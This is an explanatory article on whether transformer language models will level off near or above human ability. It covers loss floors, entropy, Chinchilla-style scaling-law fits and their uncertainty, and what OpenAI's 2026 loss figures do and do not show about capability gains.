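# Whether language models will level off near or above human ability, and what would set the limit

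## The claim and the terms it depends on

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text and, after further training, answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. The models' abilities have grown fast since about 2019, largely because developers have trained bigger neural networks on more text with more computing power. Researchers give three main answers to the question of whether this growth will level off and, if it does, whether it will stop close to human ability or well above it.

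In *On the future of language models*, Cotton-Barratt (2023) argued that language models in their simplest form get their abilities by emulating the people whose writing they are trained on, so their progress should slow somewhere near the best human performance. Cotton-Barratt thought that further training, or software built around the model, might make it much better than that.

Another answer is that the ceiling is finite but above human ability. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, took a view like this in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. His instinct was that the ceiling is not below the human level, and that how far above it the ceiling lies depends on the field. There should be a lot of room to exceed humans in biology, where each specialist understands a small part of the immune system or of metabolism. The ceiling might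 be close to what humans already manage in settling conflicts between people.

The remaining answer is that no ceiling will matter in practice. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes close to this view in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He accepts that text prediction has a limit, but expects better prediction to keep bringing new abilities, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in intelligence as models near the limit.

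Others expect language models to stop short of human ability. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), the news site Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models will never bring them to the human level.

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) found several of these outcomes credible. Carlini would not be surprised if, within three to five years, models beat human experts at most economically useful mental work, or if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but Carlini knew of no comparable law for language models. People had proposed limits, such as that a model cannot produce anything more intelligent than its training data, and experiments had already gone some way past several of them. Carlini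 still believed that something fundamental would get in the way of exponential growth, but had no idea what it would be.

### How a language model is made

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all large models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them. The transformer takes in a stretch of text and, in one pass through its layers, computes a probability for every token that could come next. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information from different positions in the text. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Cotton-Barratt points out that a single pass, which amounts to multiplying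 some large matrices, can use a lot of stored knowledge but can do rather little to work out anything new.

Pretraining produces a base model by setting the network's weights, which start as random numbers. The training program repeatedly runs the network on real text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more probable. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

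Researchers track pretraining by its loss, the average surprise of the model at the true next token. For a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. A model that gave every true token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Certainty about every token would bring the loss to zero. Perplexity expresses the same quantity as a number of options: it is e raised to the power L. On a held-out sample of its own code, OpenAI reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. With natural logarithms, these correspond to an even choice among 2.7 and 2.5 tokens. Since text is partly unpredictable, no predictor can reach zero, and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach on given data is the loss floor. Formulas known as scaling laws describe how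 loss falls towards it as models, data and computing power grow.

Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. In one common method, the model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. Carlini describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by giving its existing model V3 many hard problems and training it to do more of what had led to right answers and less of what had led to wrong ones.

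This stage does not show up in the loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss describes only the raw base model. The loss also does not reflect inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it answers. A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, or make many attempts at one problem. Both spread the work over many passes through the network, and both can raise performance a great deal without changing the weights, and therefore the loss.

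### Four meanings of "convergence"

When people say that language models are converging, they may mean that loss is nearing its floor, that test scores are nearing the maximum, that progress is slowing, or that rival models are becoming more alike. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Nobody knows where the floor on loss lies for OpenAI's code or for any other large sample of real text, so a flattening curve would be the only visible sign of it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. An observer in late 2025 could easily have taken this for the approach to the floor. From February 2026 the loss fell about seven times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays the philosopher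 Toby Ord's concern that the curve's mathematical shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Models also improved rapidly during the flat years. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Yet they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, a single number fitted to results on many tests, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Even if pretraining loss had really reached its floor, models could still improve this way.

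When models score near the top of a test, the result mainly shows that the test has become too easy. This is called saturation, and it is the subject of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered the problem early in 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks the model can complete, in human working time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because too few tasks remained that the model could not do. In November, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adding that the same capabilities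 "are getting harder to measure". Comparisons over long periods therefore have to switch tests as models improve. When the research institute Epoch AI compared the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it used the tests that mattered in each period and found dramatic gains in both.

Progress can slow for reasons other than a technical limit. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models to aircraft. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but supersonic flight turned out to cost too much, and airliners today still resemble the Boeing 747. Language models might likewise plateau far below any technical ceiling, since the cost of training the leading ones grows about fivefold each year and existing models already serve many purposes well.

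On the Epoch Capabilities Index, rival companies' models have become close in ability while the top score has kept rising. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026) reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had been well ahead of its competitors for about a year, during which the top score did not rise. The Dwarkesh Podcast offers an explanation for the later closeness that doesn't involve a common limit, which is that followers can extract training data from the leaders' public services.

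### What counts as human level

"Human level" means little until someone says which humans. The median adult, a trained expert, the best individual alive and a large organisation are all reasonable reference points, but their abilities differ widely.

In software, the same measurement can support calling a model "superhuman", "about human" or "far below human", depending on the standard of comparison. By METR's figure, Claude Opus 4.6 could, in February 2026, complete programming tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, with a success rate that METR usually sets at one half. The median adult cannot program, so the model was already far above that standard. It was roughly level with a professional on self-contained jobs of a day or so, and behind on longer ones. The figure does not show how the model compares with the best programmer in the world, who might finish the same job in a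 fraction of the time or see a solution that ordinary professionals would miss. A company with a hundred engineers puts in something like 200,000 working hours a year on connected projects, and a 12-hour task is tiny by comparison.

The choice of task matters as much. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), Oh and Linzen argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do, so they have already passed people on the task used in pretraining. By 2018 language models had also beaten the human score on a reading comprehension test, but Second Thoughts remarks in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) that they were still useless for most work.

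One remedy is to replace the single threshold with a scale. The textbook chapter *AI Safety 101* presents such a scale for artificial general intelligence (AGI), called the (t,n)-AGI framework. A system qualifies as (t,n)-AGI if it outperforms n human experts working together for time t on most mental tasks. The scale runs from a low bar, such as one expert working for one minute, to a very high one, such as a thousand experts working for a year.

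On such a scale, the near-human and superhuman answers overlap. Cotton-Barratt describes language models as emulating humanity's collective intelligence and puts the slowdown near peak human performance. A model that matched the best specialist in every field would be at that supposed ceiling but still know more than any person who has ever lived. It might also work much faster than people, which Cotton-Barratt counts as a possible form of superintelligence in itself.

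### What a ceiling holds fixed

A ceiling is a level that performance approaches but does not pass, however much of some resource developers add. Whether language models have one therefore depends on what developers are allowed to add or change.

Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two idealised predictors. W_Omega continues any text in line with the true distribution of human writing, including writing from worlds slightly different from ours. W_Text is the best predictor that machine learning could produce from the human text that actually exists, with a network of less than astronomical size and a finite amount of computing, such as a year of all the world's present computing power. Real models fall short of W_Text because they train on less text and predict even that text less well. If a prompt calls for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, W_Omega would probably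 give it correctly most of the time and W_Text almost never, because one pass through the network is too short a calculation. This limit shifts if the model can write out its working. The Effective Altruism Forum post *quick thoughts on language models* similarly argues that perfect next-token prediction would be far superhuman, but that it is unclear whether scaling current methods would come anywhere near it.

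Whether a measured ceiling holds also depends on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best scores that models reach on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of the six, a boundary fitted to earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematical reasoning the boundary kept rising, so later models reached higher scores with the same pretraining computation.

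Any ceiling also depends on the prompts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) treats each of its ceilings as conditional on the process that generates the prompts, because if every possible prompt were allowed, the best score on a test with fixed answers would trivially be 100%. Other limits apply to any model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a maximum reliability for each task from information that the input lacks, although supplying more context or tools raises the level a model can reach in practice. A ceiling on language models would not be a ceiling on artificial intelligence as a whole. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes expects language models to plateau but considers 10 or 20 years ample time for someone to invent and scale up a different technique.

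With these distinctions, the claim that transformers converge at a superhuman level can be put precisely. Choose a family of tasks and a scale of performance with no built-in top, because any score out of 100 must level off eventually. Choose a human reference point H on that scale. Keep the transformer design, and say whether reinforcement learning, chains of thought and outside tools are allowed. Then let model size, data and computing power all grow together. The claim is that the best attainable performance approaches a finite value P*, with

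H < P* < T,

where T is the best that any system of any design could achieve on those tasks. The left-hand inequality separates the claim from the near-human answer. The right-hand one makes it a claim about transformers, for if P* equalled T the limit would belong to the tasks and no other design could do better.

P* might be finite and still far beyond anything people can use or afford, in which case the ceiling wouldn't matter in practice. Growth without a ceiling doesn't guarantee large gains either. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says that scores on many reinforcement learning tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. On a scale with no top, such a curve never levels off, but each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the training time the previous one took, so a budget would run out while the curve was still rising.

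Evidence against the claim could take several forms. Performance might level off at or below H while every resource was still growing, or it might reach T. A different design given the same resources might also level off at the same performance, which would suggest that the data or the training method set the limit. The first test requires every resource to be growing because a model short of data can look like a design at its limit. Amodei compared scaling to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out.

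A curve that is still rising is harder to interpret, because a believer in a limit can always move P* higher. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, in its own much smaller case, sensibly accepts a fitted limit only where the curve has already gone flat, and would report a curve that was still rising as a lower bound. The claim about transformers as a whole becomes testable when its defender names a value in advance, such as a time horizon that no transformer will ever exceed. Carlini likewise asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it now, and to admit the error if a model crosses it.

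## The lowest loss that prediction can reach

After "She ordered a cup of", one writer continues with "coffee" and another with "tea", and nothing earlier in the text determines which. The best any predictor can do is give each word the probability with which writers use it in that context. Even then, it can't be certain of the next word, so loss has a floor above zero. The floor's existence is undisputed, but its position is very uncertain. Small changes in how researchers fit the same training runs can move the estimated floor by more than the gap between it and a large model's loss.

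### Entropy and cross-entropy

Suppose that writers continue the sentence with "coffee" half of the time, "tea" a quarter of the time and "cocoa" a quarter of the time. Let p stand for these true probabilities and q for the ones that a model assigns. The model's expected loss at this point is the cross-entropy of p and q,

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

where the sum runs over every possible next token y. If q equals p, the loss is ½ log 2 + ½ log 4, or about 1.04. This figure is the entropy of p, written H(p). A bolder model that puts 80% on "coffee" and 10% on each of the others does better whenever "coffee" comes, but its average loss is 1.26. A model that gives each word one third averages 1.10.

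The excess over the entropy is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. Writing log q as log p − log(p/q) splits the loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), with D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence D is 0.22 for the bold model and 0.06 for the even-handed one. It can never be negative. Since log x ≤ x − 1, we have −D = Σ p log(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, where the last sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is zero only when q = p.

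Each position in a real text has its own context x and its own true probabilities, so the loss over a whole body of text is an average:

L(q) = average of H(pₓ) + average of D(pₓ‖qₓ).

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls the average entropy the irreducible loss and the average divergence the reducible loss. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* gives the same identity and stresses that the entropy term depends only on the data. A bigger model or a longer training run can therefore reduce only the divergence.

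A model's measured loss is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's prediction error, and the measurement doesn't separate the two. A loss of 1.26 might come from a poor predictor of fairly regular text or from a perfect predictor of more random text. Each measured loss is therefore only an upper bound on the entropy, which a better model may lower. To estimate the entropy itself, researchers have to go beyond the losses that models have achieved.

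### The scaling law of 2022

The usual method is to train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses and read off the level that the curve approaches. The best-known fit comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, they trained more than 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the final losses with the formula

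L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is now the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each term corresponds to one reason why a trained model has the loss it has:

- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which in the words of Hoffmann and colleagues "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".
- A/N^a is the extra loss of a transformer that has only N parameters, even if its training were perfect.
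- B/D^b is the extra loss that remains because training takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

Together, the terms in N and D correspond to the divergence. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

The team then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of this size the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

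With ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens it gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81.

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this step requires a hundred times as much computation. It halves the gap between the loss and its floor, from about 0.25 to 0.12, and another hundredfold increase would halve it again. Perplexity falls from 6.9, which is as uncertain as an even choice among 6.9 tokens, to 6.1, and its floor is 5.4.

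Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, point out that under this formula a model would need infinite computation to reach E. They illustrate the remaining distance with an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities and the model's, and must decide which of the two produced a text. On average, each token of real text moves the judge's log-odds by the divergence. Starting from even odds, the judge would need about 18 tokens to become 99% sure if the divergence is 0.25, and about 36 if it is half that. Human judges miss most of the evidence, and Barnett and Besiroglu guess that they would need between ten and a few hundred times as many tokens.

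If the formula holds, E makes up nearly all of the loss at a large enough scale. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that at that scale every way of dividing a budget between parameters and tokens works equally well, and scaling laws of this kind can no longer guide training.

The 2022 constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the same formula again. They obtained

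L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The original fit was off because the fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and so stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 added further error, inflating the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

With the new constants, the predicted loss is 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger in both respects. The old prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is just below the new floor, so no model could reach it according to the new fit. The gap is small compared with the standard error of 0.03 on the new E, but it shows that a fitted floor is not reliable to the second decimal place.

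A later check was more reassuring about the formula's main use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper can be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15%. All three gave similar constants and the same advice of about 20 training tokens per parameter.

### Why a fitted floor is an extrapolation

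The chart that Besiroglu and colleagues digitised shows losses on a scale from 2 to 5. Both values of E, 1.69 and 1.82, are below that range, so they depend heavily on the shape the researchers assumed for the curve. Over the measured range, a curve that falls quickly towards a high floor can look almost the same as one that falls slowly towards a low floor. The two fits show this trade-off, as the one with the higher floor also has the faster-falling data term.

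Schaeffer and colleagues tested this sensitivity by adding a constant to every parameter count, as might happen if one researcher counts the table that stores the vocabulary and another leaves it out. As the constant went from about minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted E rose from 1.565 to 1.897. They call the rise gentle, which is fair for advice on dividing a budget. But it is too large for estimating how much room is left, because the shift of 0.33 exceeds the whole distance of 0.25 in the worked example. The ends of the range are extreme, since the smallest model had only 42 million parameters.

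Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for all the curves that match a set of training runs at least as well as the one the standard fitting procedure returns. They extended these curves to 300 times the computation of the largest run on four published sets of runs. The curves then differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in how much computation they predicted a given loss would take. Some of this spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but better fitting does not remove the problem. On artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

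All of these curves share one formula, and other formulas are in use. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues proposed one in 2020 that has no constant term,

L = (A/N^(a/b) + B/D)^b,

so its loss goes to zero when parameters and data both grow without limit. The formula in *Skaling* (2026) keeps E but raises the sum of the other two terms to an extra power. It mostly predicts larger models better than the 2022 formula does. At the largest scale its error was about six times smaller in one comparison and nearly the same in another. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the errors of the 2022 formula grow as the gap in computation widens between the fitted models and the predicted ones. Hoffmann and colleagues had themselves noticed a curvature that their formula ignores, because fits to their smallest, middle and largest runs pointed in different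 directions.

Data on real progress have not settled the matter either. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It set E to zero in most versions of its analysis because E was hard to estimate from the data, and its preferred version still accounted for about 91% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to. A formula with no floor was therefore compatible with a decade of falling losses.

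Even a perfectly fitted E would hold only for one kind of text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimated E at about 1.87 on the web collection C4, assuming equal exponents for parameters and data. Chinchilla's loss varied widely with the kind of text. It was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.48 on court opinions, 0.67 on web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. (Bits use logarithms to base 2, and one bit equals 0.69 nats, the natural-logarithm unit used so far.) Each figure is an upper bound on the lowest loss possible for that text, so the floor for the GitHub code is at most 0.34. The E of a training mixture is an average over the kinds of text in it and changes with their proportions.

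The floor also depends on the choice of tokens. The same text, with an entropy of 1 bit per character, has a floor of 2.1 nats per token if tokens average three characters and 2.8 if they average four. The 1.69 figure is for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so it can't be compared with a per-token loss that another laboratory reports using different tokens and data. Researchers who compare different models therefore usually divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes rather than tokens.

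The floor also depends on how much earlier text the predictor can see. More context can lower the average entropy but never raise it. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, ran four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on various texts. On web pages, the loss per character was still falling at about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. On poems, the loss was higher and did seem to level off, though this may partly reflect what the models had been trained on. The slow fall agrees with an old conjecture by Hilberg that entropy per character shrinks towards zero as the context grows, although the decline is much slower than estimates from shorter texts had implied. If the conjecture is right, each fixed context length has its own floor, but no floor above zero holds for all lengths.

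Measurements up to any finite length cannot settle this. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed pattern may or may not continue. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the rate of the decline as a property of the text and derives scaling exponents from that rate.

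### How far published estimates differ

Researchers tried to measure the entropy of English long before language models existed. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and calculated bounds on the entropy from how often they were right. Cover and King later asked people to bet on the next letter, and others used data compression, since the better a program predicts a text, the less space it needs to store it. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) collects these estimates. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model and found 2.56 nats per token, or roughly 1 bit per character, which fits Shannon's range.

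Ravanbakhsh and colleagues provide some of the newest figures, which they needed to separate reducible from irreducible loss. For English prose from web pages collected in August 2026, their central value is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. For a collection of educational web pages, with only 512 bytes of context, they extrapolated a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best public model they tried on it, Kimi K2, reached 0.638. The table converts all figures to bits per character, counting one byte as one character.

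| Estimate | Text and method | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Printed English; people guess, 100 letters of context | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King | English; people bet | 1.25 to 1.35 |
| Teahan and Cleary | English; data compression | 1.46 |
| Kontoyiannis | One million characters by one author; string matching | 1.77 |
| *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* | A language model's loss | about 1 |
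| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Educational web pages, 512 bytes of context; extrapolation | 0.59 |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages of August 2026; extrapolation | 0.46 (0.38 to 0.48) |

The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest. Differences between the texts explain part of the spread. Much of the rest comes from the method, because a compression program or a language model can only give an upper bound. Better predictors with longer contexts have lowered that bound, and nothing in the table suggests that it has stopped falling.

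Statistical estimates that don't use a language model also vary. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) put the entropy of a billion-word collection at no more than about 3.7 bits per word and that of the much smaller Penn Treebank at 1.5. The best language models at the time had losses of 4.6 and 6.0 bits per word, respectively.

The uncertainty about the floor is large enough to matter for forecasting. One open model with 9.7 billion parameters had a loss of 0.446 nats per byte on the August 2026 pages. That is between 0.11 and 0.19 nats per byte above the floor, depending on where the floor lies in the range given by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues.

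### The floor is not human level

E measures how random the text is, which has little to do with how much ability it takes to predict the text as well as possible. So E doesn't mark the point at which a model becomes as good as the people who wrote the text. A record of coin tosses has a floor of 0.69 nats per toss, and a program that always gives heads a probability of one half reaches it. In Cotton-Barratt's division problem, the digits of the remainder follow from the question, so they add almost nothing to the floor. But a predictor at the floor would have to get them right, and hardly anyone could do that in their head.

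No person reaches the lowest possible loss, and people predict text less well than current models do. Predicting text is also a different task from writing it. A chemist needs to know some chemistry to write a paper, but a perfect predictor needs the right probabilities for what every chemist, lawyer and poet would write next, often before it is clear which of them is writing.

Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if nobody can tell a model's output from human text, the model must be at least as competent as the people who wrote that text. A model at the floor would meet this condition. They add that a competent model need not be indistinguishable from people, and give the example of Go, where a program can be very strong and still play in a way that is easy to tell from a person's. Such a program might well predict records of human games badly, because it gives little probability to the mistakes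 people make. A model can therefore surpass people at a task while its loss on human text is far above E, and training that rewards winning may even raise the loss.

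## How loss relates to ability, and what the laboratories' figures show

Only observation can show which abilities come with a given loss. The leading companies rarely published the losses of their best models until November 2026, when OpenAI released a record of its models' losses starting with GPT-3.5. Anthropic responded with its own figures less than two weeks later. In OpenAI's account, major new abilities arrived as loss fell. Anthropic's comparison includes models with almost the same loss but very different abilities, which makes it hard to infer a limit on ability from a lower limit on loss.

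### OpenAI's record

Pachocki matches the losses OpenAI measured on its own code with abilities the company noticed in models at each level of loss. He leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data make code a poor test of what they could do.

| Loss | Equivalent even choice | Model | Ability that Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.7 tokens | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
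| about 0.91 | 2.5 tokens | GPT-4 | Productive use of chains of thought |
| below 0.8 | under 2.2 tokens | Recent models | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 tokens | A model given open mathematics problems | Groundbreaking results, one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 tokens | None yet | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki drew up this list after the fact, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making the same point. Mowshowitz also doubts that the mathematical results show what lower loss can do, because everything else about the models was improving over the same years. The last row is a forecast, but it doesn't specify an ability, so almost any striking advance would seem to confirm it.

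Pachocki concedes that loss has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different test sets and training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It does not reflect advances made after pretraining, especially chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI possible by using the same test set, with OpenAI's permission, and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gives a loss of 0.819 for the base model of MAI-2. That is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman calls the shared test set a special case and suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte.

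### The fall of 2026

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's losses, one falling by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and the other by 0.156 a year after that. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit, so the steeper line does not depend on that model.

A scaling law would predict the opposite. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, and the loss falls less each year. So steady growth in computing power can't explain the bend. OpenAI must have increased computing power much faster than before or found better methods or data, or the test doesn't measure the same thing in old and new models.

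OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing. Automation played a smaller part, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. The acceleration could therefore be a one-off. If OpenAI put several years of accumulated research into a few models at once, the pace will drop when that research is used up. The longer-term average would then be a better guide to the underlying pace than 0.156. That average is about 0.04 a year, because loss fell by 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4, released in March 2023, to the model at 0.76.

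Toby Ord's worry about a measurement artefact is harder to assess, because an artefact could arise in several ways. Mowshowitz mentions a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o that OpenAI may not have corrected for. If the newer tokens were 5% longer on average, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would correspond to about 0.955 in the newer tokens, and GPT-4o, at 0.904, would have improved on it by 0.05 rather than 0.006. Such a correction would make the earlier years look less flat, but it wouldn't affect the fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

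The training data are a more serious concern. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly model designs and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on one fixed data set is not a fair comparison of models trained on different data. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs only 3.7 times. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards. But if something similar holds at OpenAI, the loss on its test set reflects both general improvement and changes in how closely the training data resemble OpenAI's code, since training on more code makes models better at predicting code whether or not they improve at anything else.

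Two pieces of evidence suggest that the fall is at least partly real. Microsoft's 0.819 is far below the roughly 0.90 of OpenAI's models before 2026, so low losses on this test set are not unique to OpenAI's training. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 also reports, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), that Anthropic's separately measured curve drops sharply with an unreleased model from November 2026.

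OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing losses on other kinds of text, along with the date and computing power of each pretraining run. If the loss curve for novels or court opinions bends in the same month, a shift towards code can't be the main cause. Training dates would help reveal any backlog, since a model's release can come long after the research behind it.

### The distance to the floor

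If a model has a loss of 0.761 and its successor has a loss of 0.732, the share of the possible improvement that the successor has achieved depends on where the floor lies. The table gives this share for four assumed floors. Its last column uses the rate from the Chinchilla example, in which a hundredfold increase in computation halves the gap. That rate comes from other text and older models, so the column gives only a rough idea of scale.

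| Assumed floor | Gap before | Gap after | Share of the gap removed | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.061 | 0.032 | 48% | about 70-fold |
| 0.60 | 0.161 | 0.132 | 18% | about 4-fold |
| 0.40 | 0.361 | 0.332 | 8% | about 1.7-fold |
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 4% | about 1.3-fold |

The row for a floor of zero shows only the extreme case. If the floor is 0.70, the successor has made nearly half of the progress that remained, and pretraining on this data is close to finished. The same fall in loss is only a small part of the remaining progress if the floor is 0.40, and most of the possible reduction is still ahead.

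OpenAI's record is no basis for choosing one row over another. It plots loss against release date, not model size, data or computation. The curve has steepened since early 2026, so there is no flattening from which to estimate a floor. If the steep line continued, loss would pass 0.70 within five months of reaching 0.761 and hit zero within five years. The line must therefore bend at some point, but the data don't show when.

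The flat stretch before 2026, when GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, did not mark a floor. The larger GPT-4.5 had already reached 0.876, and later models went below 0.8. Pachocki's interest in what happens at 0.68 presupposes a floor below that level, but he does not estimate it.

### How a small fall in loss can bring a large gain in ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. In a program, a good model predicts closing brackets and repeated variable names almost perfectly, and it matters little whether a comment begins with "This" or "The". A few tokens determine whether the program works, such as the one that settles which algorithm to use, or a plus or minus sign in a formula.

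Suppose that a solution is 1,000 tokens long and that ten of them are decisive. At each of the ten places, a weak model gives the right token a probability of 10% and a strong model gives it 90%. Everywhere else the two are equal. Their losses on this text differ by

10 × (log 0.9 − log 0.1) / 1000 ≈ 0.022,

which is what OpenAI's models gained in a whole year before 2026. The chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right rises from one in ten billion to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the same fall of 0.022 came instead from a slight improvement at every one of the 1,000 tokens, the chance would rise only by a quarter, to 1.25 in ten billion. An equal change in loss can thus transform a model's ability or leave it almost as it was.

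The length of a task makes the relation steeper still. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps this gives:

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

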